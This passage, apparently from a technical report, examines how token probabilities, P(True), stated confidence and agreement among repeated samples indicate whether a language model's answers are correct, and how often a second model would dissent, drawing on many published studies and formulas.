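| Option letter, normalized | P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)) | 0.75 |
| P(True) | P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) | 0.90 |

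The sequence probability is the chance that the model generates exactly this text. The length-normalized version is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and some papers report its reciprocal, perplexity. Mean token entropy uses the probabilities of all the tokens v that the model could choose at each step. It is zero when one token has all the probability at every step, and it rises as the probability spreads out, so a threshold on it is an upper limit. The value of 0.38 is based on the assumption that the leftover probability at the second and third steps goes to a single token.

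The last three rows come from different prompts. If the publisher offers four authors as options, the answer is a single letter. The example assumes the model gives 0.60 to A (Lewis), 0.20 to the other letters together and 0.20 to words such as "The". For P(True), it assumes 0.72 on "Yes" and 0.08 on "No". Only the P(True) score reaches the publisher's threshold of 0.9, so a threshold means little until the publisher has chosen the formula.

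Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all the letters can change the ECE substantially. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated ECE with and without this step for five small open models, on five benchmarks with five prompts each. The two values differed by 0.149 on average. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B classifying the sentiment of short texts, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalized ones.

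*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) found that normalizing raised the average AUROC of Gemma 3 4B from 0.538 to 0.748, while GLM-4 9B stayed at 0.79. Normalizing hardly changed ECE, which seems to conflict with Karmakar and Chatterjee's result. The prompts may explain the difference, since Karmakar and Chatterjee saw the largest shifts when the prompt contained worked examples or asked for reasoning, because the models then put much of their probability on tokens other than the answer letter.

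### Wording and length

A sequence probability belongs to one text, but many texts can make the same claim. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that may name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, the model names Paris 95% of the time, yet no single wording scores above 0.40. The publisher would send this claim to a second model even though no model is likely to dispute it. The probability that matters is the sum over all wordings:

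P(claim) = Σ P(text), over every text that expresses the claim

No program can list every wording, so Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers and group them by meaning, which amounts to measuring sample agreement. Asking for an answer in a fixed form, such as "true" or "false", takes less computation, and it suits a publisher who checks claims but not one who asks open questions.

The usual correction for length can hide uncertainty. Suppose the model answers the question about *Babbitt* in a full sentence, which adds nine tokens with a probability of 0.99 each. The sequence probability falls slightly, from 0.56 to 0.52, but the length-normalized probability rises from 0.83 to 0.95. The tokens that name the author are no more probable than before, but the answer now passes the threshold.

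*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) warns that the same thing happens in long reasoning traces, where a few very confident tokens can mask many low-confidence stretches when confidence is averaged over the whole trace. Its method therefore scores shorter windows of text and discards traces with low scores. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) audited this method and concluded that, on the traces it examined, much of what the filter detects is the effect of length. If that holds more widely, a publisher could get much of the filter's benefit by counting tokens.

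### After written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of the answer token is conditional on that reasoning. Suppose that 60% of the reasoning traces a model generates for some claim end in X and 40% end in Y, and that the final token has a probability of 0.99 each time. If the traces that end in Y leave 0.01 for X, the overall probability of X is

P(X) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60

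However, the publisher's program has only one trace, and the score is 0.99 whether that trace ends in X or Y, so no threshold can separate the two answers. If a second model always answers X, it will contradict the first model on about 40% of runs, and the first model's score will be 0.99 on all of them. Including the probabilities of the reasoning tokens does not solve this, because the product over hundreds of tokens is close to zero and depends heavily on the wording.

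Welch and colleagues measured the effect in models that answer questions about images. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much a system gains by withholding its least confident answers. The ratio is 1 when confidence ranks the answers perfectly and 0 when the ranking is random. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems.

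| | Answers directly | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ratio for sequence probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Ratio for P(True) | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Ratio for sample agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

The model got better at the problems, but its sequence probability became useless for finding the remaining errors. The effect was less severe on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions presented as images, where the ratio was 0.357 for the version trained to reason and 0.450 for the model that answered directly.

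To find the cause, Welch and colleagues took about 3,900 answers that also appeared in the model's reasoning, masked each mention of the answer there, and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Since the answers did not change, the improvement must come from the change in the score. Much of the final token's high probability apparently reflects how easy it is to repeat an answer already in the text.

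The program also has to read the right token. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason step by step, the replies often began with a word such as "The" or "Let". A scoring program that looked for the answer in the first character measured average accuracy on a set of science questions at 14%, compared with 80% for prompts that did not ask for reasoning. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered nearly all of the loss. A confidence score taken from the first token of such a reply would have little to do with the answer.

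### How post-training changes calibration

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and give better answers, a stage called post-training. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the probabilities the pre-trained model gave to answer options closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training made the match much worse. The report shows this only in two plots.

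A simple case shows why this might happen. Suppose that, on questions of some kind, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time, and the model cannot tell which questions are which. Let q be the probability it gives to A. Pre-training minimizes the average of the negative log-probability of the correct token:

loss = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.6, the calibrated value. Nakkiran and colleagues argue more generally that if a pre-trained model were overconfident in some regular way, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probabilities that were too high, so training should remove any such fault that is easy to learn to correct.

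Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers behaves differently. The expected reward is

reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, when the model always answers A. Unlike RLCR, this reward has no penalty for the resulting overconfidence. Xie and colleagues explain the overconfidence of post-trained models in a similar way. Training pushes q toward 1, though q need not reach it, because common methods limit how far each update can move the model.

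Their experiment started from the released Qwen3-4B, which had already undergone reinforcement learning. They trained it further in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning applies the next-token loss used in pre-training to examples of good answers. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and DPO trains the model to prefer the better of two answers. The confidence scores are normalized label probabilities on four classification tasks and P(True) on three others.

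| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly improved both calibration and discrimination. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but only the lower AUROC for DPO supports this. ECE fell under both methods, which Xie and colleagues attribute to better accuracy. The released model had already undergone reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised training can repair calibration but doesn't show that reinforcement learning damages it. The training data also covered all seven test tasks, so the repair may be weaker on unfamiliar questions.

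Comparisons across training stages give more direct evidence that DPO can harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the pre-trained and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, although they measured confidence from grouped samples. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found marked overconfidence after DPO in a version of Llama 3.1 8B.

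Because of these differences, a threshold chosen for one model may not work for another. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), a group of GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions had an average probability of 0.96, and 93% of them were right. In a group of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar average, only 55% were right. Most answers in both groups would pass the publisher's threshold of 0.9.

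### Saturation in token scores

Token probabilities can take many more values than a stated percentage, but they can cluster near the maximum just as badly. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Recalibration brought average expected calibration error below 5% on most benchmarks, but it cannot separate tied scores.

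Xie and colleagues show how saturation limits an operator's control over a working system. Their system resembles the publisher's cascade, except that low confidence triggers a document search instead of a call to a second model. On TriviaQA, the released Qwen3-4B triggered a search for 25.0% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 30.6% at 0.9. Nearly all of its scores were therefore close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold hardly changed how often the system searched. After supervised fine-tuning, the same thresholds triggered searches for 1.6% and 83.5% of questions.

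The saturated score was still useful. Searching on a quarter of the questions raised accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, about half of the 17.8 points gained by searching on all of them. The released model had no setting between these two. The fine-tuned model, at a threshold of 0.7, searched on 58% of questions and gained 18.8 of a possible 19.8 points.

### Token probability and stated confidence on the same answers

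Karmakar and Chatterjee collected both signals from five small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. After each answer, they asked the model for its confidence as a decimal.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
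| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Token probability was also too high, but by much less. On four easier benchmarks, the difference between the two signals was usually small, and stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated. The large difference may therefore be specific to small models on questions far too hard for them.

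Calibration aside, stated confidence is unusable if the program can't find a number in the reply, a problem that token probability avoids. With one of the prompts, Mistral 7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of the sentiment questions.

*Not One Belief* compares how well the signals separate right answers from wrong ones, using Qwen2.5-7B on about 200 TriviaQA questions. The model answered each question. A simulated user then disputed the answer and proposed a wrong one, and the model answered again. Both sets of figures concern whether the current answer is right.

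| Signal | ECE, first answer | ECE, second answer | AUROC, first answer | AUROC, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

On the first answers, both token-based scores were far better than stated confidence, which agrees with Kumaran's results on multiple-choice questions. After the user's challenge, stated confidence did better than length-normalized probability, and only P(True) still performed well.

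The two signals moved in opposite directions even when the user only asked the model to answer again. Stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average and length-normalized probability rose by 0.14, while P(True) hardly moved. Only 5 of the 200 answers changed from right to wrong, and none changed from wrong to right, so neither shift reflected a real change in accuracy. The rise in token probability probably has the same cause as the effect of written reasoning, which is that the model can easily repeat an answer already in the conversation.

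The exact pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. In later checks on four other models, length-normalized probability rose in three, but stated confidence did not fall consistently in any other model family. Still, a publisher who uses token probability should take it from the model's first direct answer, not from a reply to a follow-up question. If the model reasons before answering, P(True) looks safer than the probability of the answer itself, though the MathVista results show that P(True) can deteriorate too.

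All of these comparisons use correctness as the target, not dissent.

### Access to the probabilities

If the publisher runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can read the full probability distribution at every step. Most of the experiments above used such models. Access to a commercial model's token probabilities depends on the provider and can also depend on the model. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* used token probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in January 2025, but Xie and colleagues warn that some providers' interfaces may not return them. The publisher should check the documentation for the exact model it plans to use, and check again before switching to a newer one.

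Even a program with access to token probabilities may receive them for only the most probable tokens at each step. Xie and colleagues requested the top 20 and assigned zero probability to any missing token. If "No" is missing from that list and "Yes" is present, P(True) is exactly 1, which adds to saturation. Karmakar and Chatterjee requested the top 200 and found every option letter on only 78.6% of MMLU-Pro questions, although the missing letters had very little total probability. A short list is therefore usually enough for option letters, but it gives only an approximation of mean token entropy, which depends on the whole vocabulary.

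## Agreement among repeated answers from one model

Sample agreement is the share of a model's repeated answers that match. The publisher can measure it with any provider because it requires neither a stated confidence number nor token probabilities. However, ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer.

### From repeated answers to a score

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency, the method on which most of this work builds. To use it as a confidence signal, a program takes four steps:

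1. It sends the question to the model k times. The temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token, must be above zero, or the samples will be nearly identical.
2. It groups the answers that mean the same, whatever reasoning led to them.
3. It returns the answer with the largest group.
4. It divides the size of that group by k and uses the result as confidence.

Wang and colleagues used only the first three steps because their goal was better answers. Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of the school math problems in the GSM8K set with 40 sampled answers per question, compared with 56.5% when it answered once. They reasoned that several methods often lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

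The fourth step relies on this idea more heavily than voting does, because a threshold works only if a large majority is rarely wrong. Voting works as long as the right answer is the most common one.

Grouping is trivial when the answers are "true" and "false", but harder when the model writes sentences. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A small language model makes the comparison, and it matched human judgment on 92.7% of the TriviaQA answers they checked. They then measure how widely the answers spread over the groups, which they call semantic entropy:

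semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the meanings c

In the original version, p(c) comes from the token probabilities of the texts in each group. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler version in which p(c) is the group's share of the samples. If ten answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1, the result is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when all ten answers agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. Groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have the same sample agreement as groups of 7 and 3, which is 0.7, but a higher entropy of 0.94 because the minority answers are more scattered. With only two possible answers, entropy and sample agreement always rank claims in the same order, so a publisher who checks true-or-false claims gains nothing from using entropy.

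In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is making a different kind of error.

### Sampling error

The share measured from k samples is an estimate of the share the model would give over an unlimited number. If that true share is p, the estimate has a standard deviation of

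√(p(1 − p) / k)

For a true share of p = 0.7 and k = 10 samples, the standard error of the measured share is about 0.14, and halving it takes 40 samples. A claim with this true share has about a 15% chance of producing nine or ten matching answers and passing the publisher's threshold of 0.9. With ten samples, the measured share also moves in steps of 0.1, so a threshold cannot usefully be set between 0.9 and 1.

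Small samples also overstate agreement when a model has no consistent answer. If a model is equally likely to answer "true" or "false", the more common answer will appear 6.2 times in ten samples on average, because the samples split evenly only about one time in four.

### The cross-runner study

More samples reduce these errors, but they don't help if a model repeats wrong answers as consistently as right ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines how often this happens, using 265,000 samples that 53 people collected for a graduate computer science course. Each person wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Several people often worked on the same question,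 so Ding could check whether an error recurred under different prompts.

Sample agreement was a weak guide to whether the majority answer was right. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt style and benchmark. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and report AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85.

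The table gives results for GPQA Diamond. Each entry covers one runner's 50 samples on one question, and the last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Majority answer right | Rank correlation | Entries with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% | 68% |
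| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1, the largest and most consistent of the three models, reached an agreement of at least 0.8 on 77% of its entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its overall error rate was 52%, so a threshold of 0.8 would have improved accuracy by only about four percentage points and discarded nearly a quarter of the answers. The same threshold was much more useful for GPT-4.1 mini with a step-by-step prompt, where 28% of the answers that met it were wrong, compared with 62% of the rest.

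Many of the confident errors recurred across runners. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every runner who tested GPT-4.1 found it confidently wrong, and on 50% at least one did. Some of these questions may be ambiguous or have an incorrect answer key, which would make the model look worse than it is.

The study's other weaknesses are that the runners may have shared code and that nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated part of it with fixed versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini, with an average agreement of 0.89 compared with 0.82, although both answered 48% of the questions correctly.

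GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models could behave differently, but a small test on Anthropic's models suggests that they also repeat wrong answers consistently. With ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached an agreement of 0.8 or more on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The corresponding error rate for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%. The sample is too small to rank the two models with confidence, but the most consistent model was not clearly the most reliable in either family.

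Sample agreement was more useful for saving computation. In a simulation, a program that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Using agreement to decide which questions to pass to a larger model worked less well. A cascade from smaller models up to GPT-4.1 answered at most 36% of questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 40% correctly, because the cascade sent its hardest questions to a model that was no more accurate.

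### Why a model repeats a wrong answer

Every sample comes from the same probability distribution. If a model has an 80% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, about 80% of 50 samples will agree on that answer, and 500 samples will only estimate the percentage more precisely. Agreement among samples measures how consistently the model gives an answer, but not whether the answer is correct.

Memorized associations are one likely cause of such concentration. Suppose many websites credit a quotation to the wrong author and a model has learned the false credit. Its samples may differ in wording and reasoning, but they all draw on the same false association. Even current models sometimes repeat the same mistake across samples on simple trivia. When Meyer and colleagues drew three further samples for each question, all three repeated the original mistake on four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors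 and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

A memorized rule can have the same effect. If a science question resembles a textbook exercise but changes one condition, the model may apply the textbook method in every attempt and reach the same wrong result.

A model can also repeat an answer because the multiple-choice options stay in the same order. If it tends to avoid the last option, it will do so in every sample. Ding gave two models 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both chose option D about 15% of the time, though D was correct on a quarter of the questions. A publisher who uses multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between samples, so that an answer that depends on position shows up as disagreement.

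Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a fixed preference on each question. For each question, they held out one runner and used the other runners' samples to estimate how likely the GPT-4.1 models were to choose each wrong answer. They then simulated independent samples with those probabilities and compared the resulting agreement with that in the held-out runner's samples. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Variation between runners, such as differences in their prompts, could explain the rest. In five open-weight models tested under the same procedure, fixed preferences reproduced nearly all of the agreement. The analysis does not show where the preferences come from, but it implies that drawing more samples will not change them.

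More samples can make the answer worse. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.6, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost never right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports that, with 64 samples per GPQA Diamond question, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose by three to four points, because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions. Among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. These are small, older models on very hard questions, so the rates should not be applied to current models.

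Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. On two sets of factual questions, semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC on the repeated errors was only 0.36 to 0.54. This follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy. A repeated error has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so right answers look at least as doubtful, and more doubtful if they vary across samples.

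As models grew larger, errors that varied across repeated answers became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Increasing model size therefore mainly removed the errors that sampling can detect.

The share of errors that repeated sampling misses depends on the model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three models on financial questions with eight samples each. Qwen3-8B gave unanimous wrong answers on 19% of the questions, almost two thirds of its errors. Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 5%, about an eighth of its errors, although it was less accurate overall. A publisher using Llama would catch more errors by sampling but would also have to check far more claims. Only 36% of Llama's answers were unanimous, compared with 82% of Qwen's.

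### Where sample agreement works well

Other studies had much better results. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) drew eight samples per question from eight open-weight models and compared twelve confidence signals, of which sample agreement was the strongest. For two Qwen3 models, its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other benchmarks.

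Sample agreement has predicted correctness better than stated confidence in direct comparisons, though not always by a clear margin. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test on SimpleQA, it separated GPT-4.1's right and wrong answers better than a corrected form of stated confidence. For GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions, Ding found rank correlations with correctness of 0.31 for sample agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the intervals overlap widely. Sample agreement can also be well calibrated, at least before the training that makes a model favour one answer, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for the pre-trained version of Mistral-7B.

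The type of question explains part of the disagreement between these studies. When the answer is a number or a name, mistakes can take many different values, as self-consistency assumes. With four options, only three answers are wrong, so mistakes are more likely to match. Accordingly, GPT-4.1 mini's correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.52 on AIME, which has numerical answers, and 0.35 on GPQA, which has four options, under the same conditions. The problem is worst for the publisher's true-or-false claims, because any two wrong answers to the same claim must match. The publisher would probably learn more by asking "Who wrote *Babbitt*?" several times than by asking whether Sinclair Lewis wrote it.

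Multiple-choice questions also let a model be right by luck, which limits every confidence signal. Suppose a model has accuracy a on questions with a chance rate of c, knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest. Then

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Even a perfect signal can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so on those pairs its AUROC is 0.5. The highest possible AUROC overall is

K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

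where the first term is the share of right answers that the model knew and the second is half the share that it guessed. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA questions, which gives K = 0.18 and a ceiling of 0.735. The AUROC of 0.605 that Althoubi measured for its sample agreement is poor, but the difficulty of the questions accounts for much of the shortfall.

The number of samples also matters. Sample agreement did worse than stated confidence in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, but they used only three extra samples, so the score could take only four values. Agreement scores also saturate when a model is very consistent, and no choice of threshold can fix this. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 gave five identical answers on 97.4% of 77 questions from a law-school admission test, and leading models repeated their few errors in all five samples.

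### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning models pose a further problem. Althoubi isolated it with Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning. The model is otherwise identical, so any difference between the two modes must come from the reasoning.

He measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives n wrong answers, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the probability that two of them coincide is

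C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if five of eight samples are wrong and four of those five are the same, C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. With reasoning turned on, this probability rose in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Nine of the comparisons could be restricted to questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The probability still rose in those nine, so the increase is not explained only by reasoning leaving harder questions wrong.

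Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Overall, reasoning made sample agreement a slightly weaker signal, lowering its AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06. A reasoning model is still the better choice for the publisher because it makes fewer mistakes, but repeated sampling is less likely to expose those that remain.

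### Weighting votes and filtering traces

Plain voting gives every sample equal weight. A program could instead give more weight to samples in which the model was more confident. If cᵢ is the confidence of sample i, the weighted share of answer a is

weighted share = Σ cᵢ (samples that answer a) / Σ cᵢ (all samples)

Suppose six samples answer "true" with a confidence of 0.5 and four answer "false" with a confidence of 0.9. "True" wins a plain vote by 6 to 4, but "false" wins by 3.6 to 3.0 if each vote is weighted by its confidence.

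The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is mixed. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Taubenfeld and colleagues' version, CISC, matches or beats plain voting with fewer samples. However, Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote over the same eight samples. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) also found no benefit from weighting by stated confidence, because stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. These findings may be compatible, since weighting can reduce the number of samples needed without improving the final answer once there are enough samples.

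Bahuguna's measurements may explain why token probabilities make poor weights for votes. Even when a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next option. The written reasoning had settled the answer by then, so majority and minority samples looked equally certain. Right answers had slightly larger margins than wrong ones across different questions, but there was no clear difference among samples for the same question, which is the comparison a vote depends on.

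Filtering is a stricter form of weighting that discards low-scoring reasoning traces before the vote. *Deep Think with Confidence* uses it, though a later audit attributed much of its effect to the length of the traces. Althoubi did not test filtering, so the 280 failures are not evidence against it. Althoubi's results do show that length is a strong signal on some tasks, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions.

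A publisher who filters traces has to choose a new threshold afterwards. If the filter removes all three minority answers from a 7–2–1 split, sample agreement rises from 0.7 to 1. Filtering may well improve the choice of answer, but it also hides the variation that the publisher wanted to use as a warning.

### Training a model to state its own agreement

The computation needed for repeated sampling would matter less if a model could learn to predict the result and state it in a single reply. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train the small open model Gemma 3 4B to do this. He registered the procedure and success criteria in advance.

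The model first answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. Cacioli turned the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model to give its most common answer with that confidence. The registered plan used only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

The plan failed. The AUROC of stated confidence on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed almost every low-confidence example, so the model could fit its training data by stating 95% confidence every time.

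Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, better than the 0.701 he got from the spread of the first token's probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with randomly shuffled confidences stayed at chance, so the improvement came from the targets rather than from practice with the format. The trained model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% on nearly every question. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Accuracy still fell to 49.7%, and on MMLU, which was not part of the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Cacioli made this change after seeing the first result, so it needs a new test.

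Despite the paper's title, the targets were based on how many samples were correct, which requires an answer key, and not on how many agreed. When the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, the agreement was 1 but the target was 5%. Using correctness also explains why the ten-sample score had an AUROC of 0.999, far above what other studies report for sample agreement. The experiment suggests that a small model can learn to recognize some of the questions it tends to get wrong, but it leaves open whether a model can learn to state how consistent its answers would be.

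### From one model's samples to another model's answer

Sample agreement measures change in a model's answer more directly than it measures the publisher's other two possible targets. If seven of ten samples give the answer X, the next sample has about a 30% chance of giving a different answer. This estimate applies only when the same question is repeated, not when someone challenges the answer.

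Dissent depends on a different quantity. Let p(X) be the probability that the first model answers X, and q(X) the probability that a second model does. If the publisher accepts X from the first model, then

P(second model dissents) = 1 − q(X)

Repeated samples from the first model estimate p(X), but the calculation doesn't use q(X). Wang and colleagues described self-consistency as a "self-ensemble", but its members all have the same training. If that training leads to a wrong answer, every sample can repeat it even when a model trained on different data answers correctly.

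Ding's data show that p and q can be far apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both highly consistent on GPQA, with average sample agreements of 0.89 and 0.94. But on 46 questions that both families answered, GPT-4.1's majority answer matched each Claude model's only 48% to 63% of the time. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer in every sample. On many of the remaining questions, a second model might have contradicted Qwen's answer, although Llama could still have given the same wrong answer in some of its samples.

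Agreement among one model's samples could still indirectly predict whether other models will disagree with it, if they tend to do so on the same claims where its own answers vary. That link would have to come from something the models have in common, such as the difficulty of the claim, and measuring its strength requires answers from other models too.

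## How a model's chance of error relates to other models' dissent

Even if the publisher knew exactly how often each of two models was right, it could not work out how often they would disagree, because that also depends on how often they fail on the same claims and whether they then give the same wrong answer.

### The disagreement rate of two models

Assume that each question has exactly one right answer. The first model is right with probability a and the second with probability b. Let p be the probability that both are right, and c the probability that their answers match when both are wrong. Every question then falls into one of four cases:

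| Case | Probability | Do the answers differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | p | no |
| Exactly one right | a + b − 2p | yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | (1 − c)(1 − a − b + p) | yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | c(1 − a − b + p) | no |

The first model alone is right with probability a − p, and the second alone with probability b − p, which add up to a + b − 2p. Both are wrong on whatever remains, 1 − a − b + p. Adding the two cases in which the answers differ gives the disagreement rate:

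D = a + b − 2p + (1 − c)(1 − a − b + p)

In the last case the models share an error, and comparing their answers cannot reveal it.

Suppose both models are right on 80% of claims and c is 0.6. If their errors are independent, p is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they tend to fail on the same claims, p is higher, say 0.75.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.64 | 0.75 |
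| Exactly one right | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.024 | 0.09 |
| Disagreement rate D | 0.336 | 0.16 |

When errors are correlated, each model makes as many mistakes as when they are independent, but the shared errors almost quadruple. The publisher sees less than half as much disagreement and might wrongly conclude that the models are doing well. Out of 200 mistakes by the first model, the second contradicts 176 if errors are independent and only 110 if they are correlated.

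On true-or-false claims, where c is always 1, the correlated models would disagree only 10% of the time and share an error 15% of the time.

D falls as p or c rises, so its limits come from their extreme values. Both models can't be right more often than the weaker one is, so p is at most the smaller of a and b. It is at least a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Putting these into the formula, with c at 1 and 0 respectively, gives

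|a − b| ≤ D ≤ min(1, 2 − a − b)

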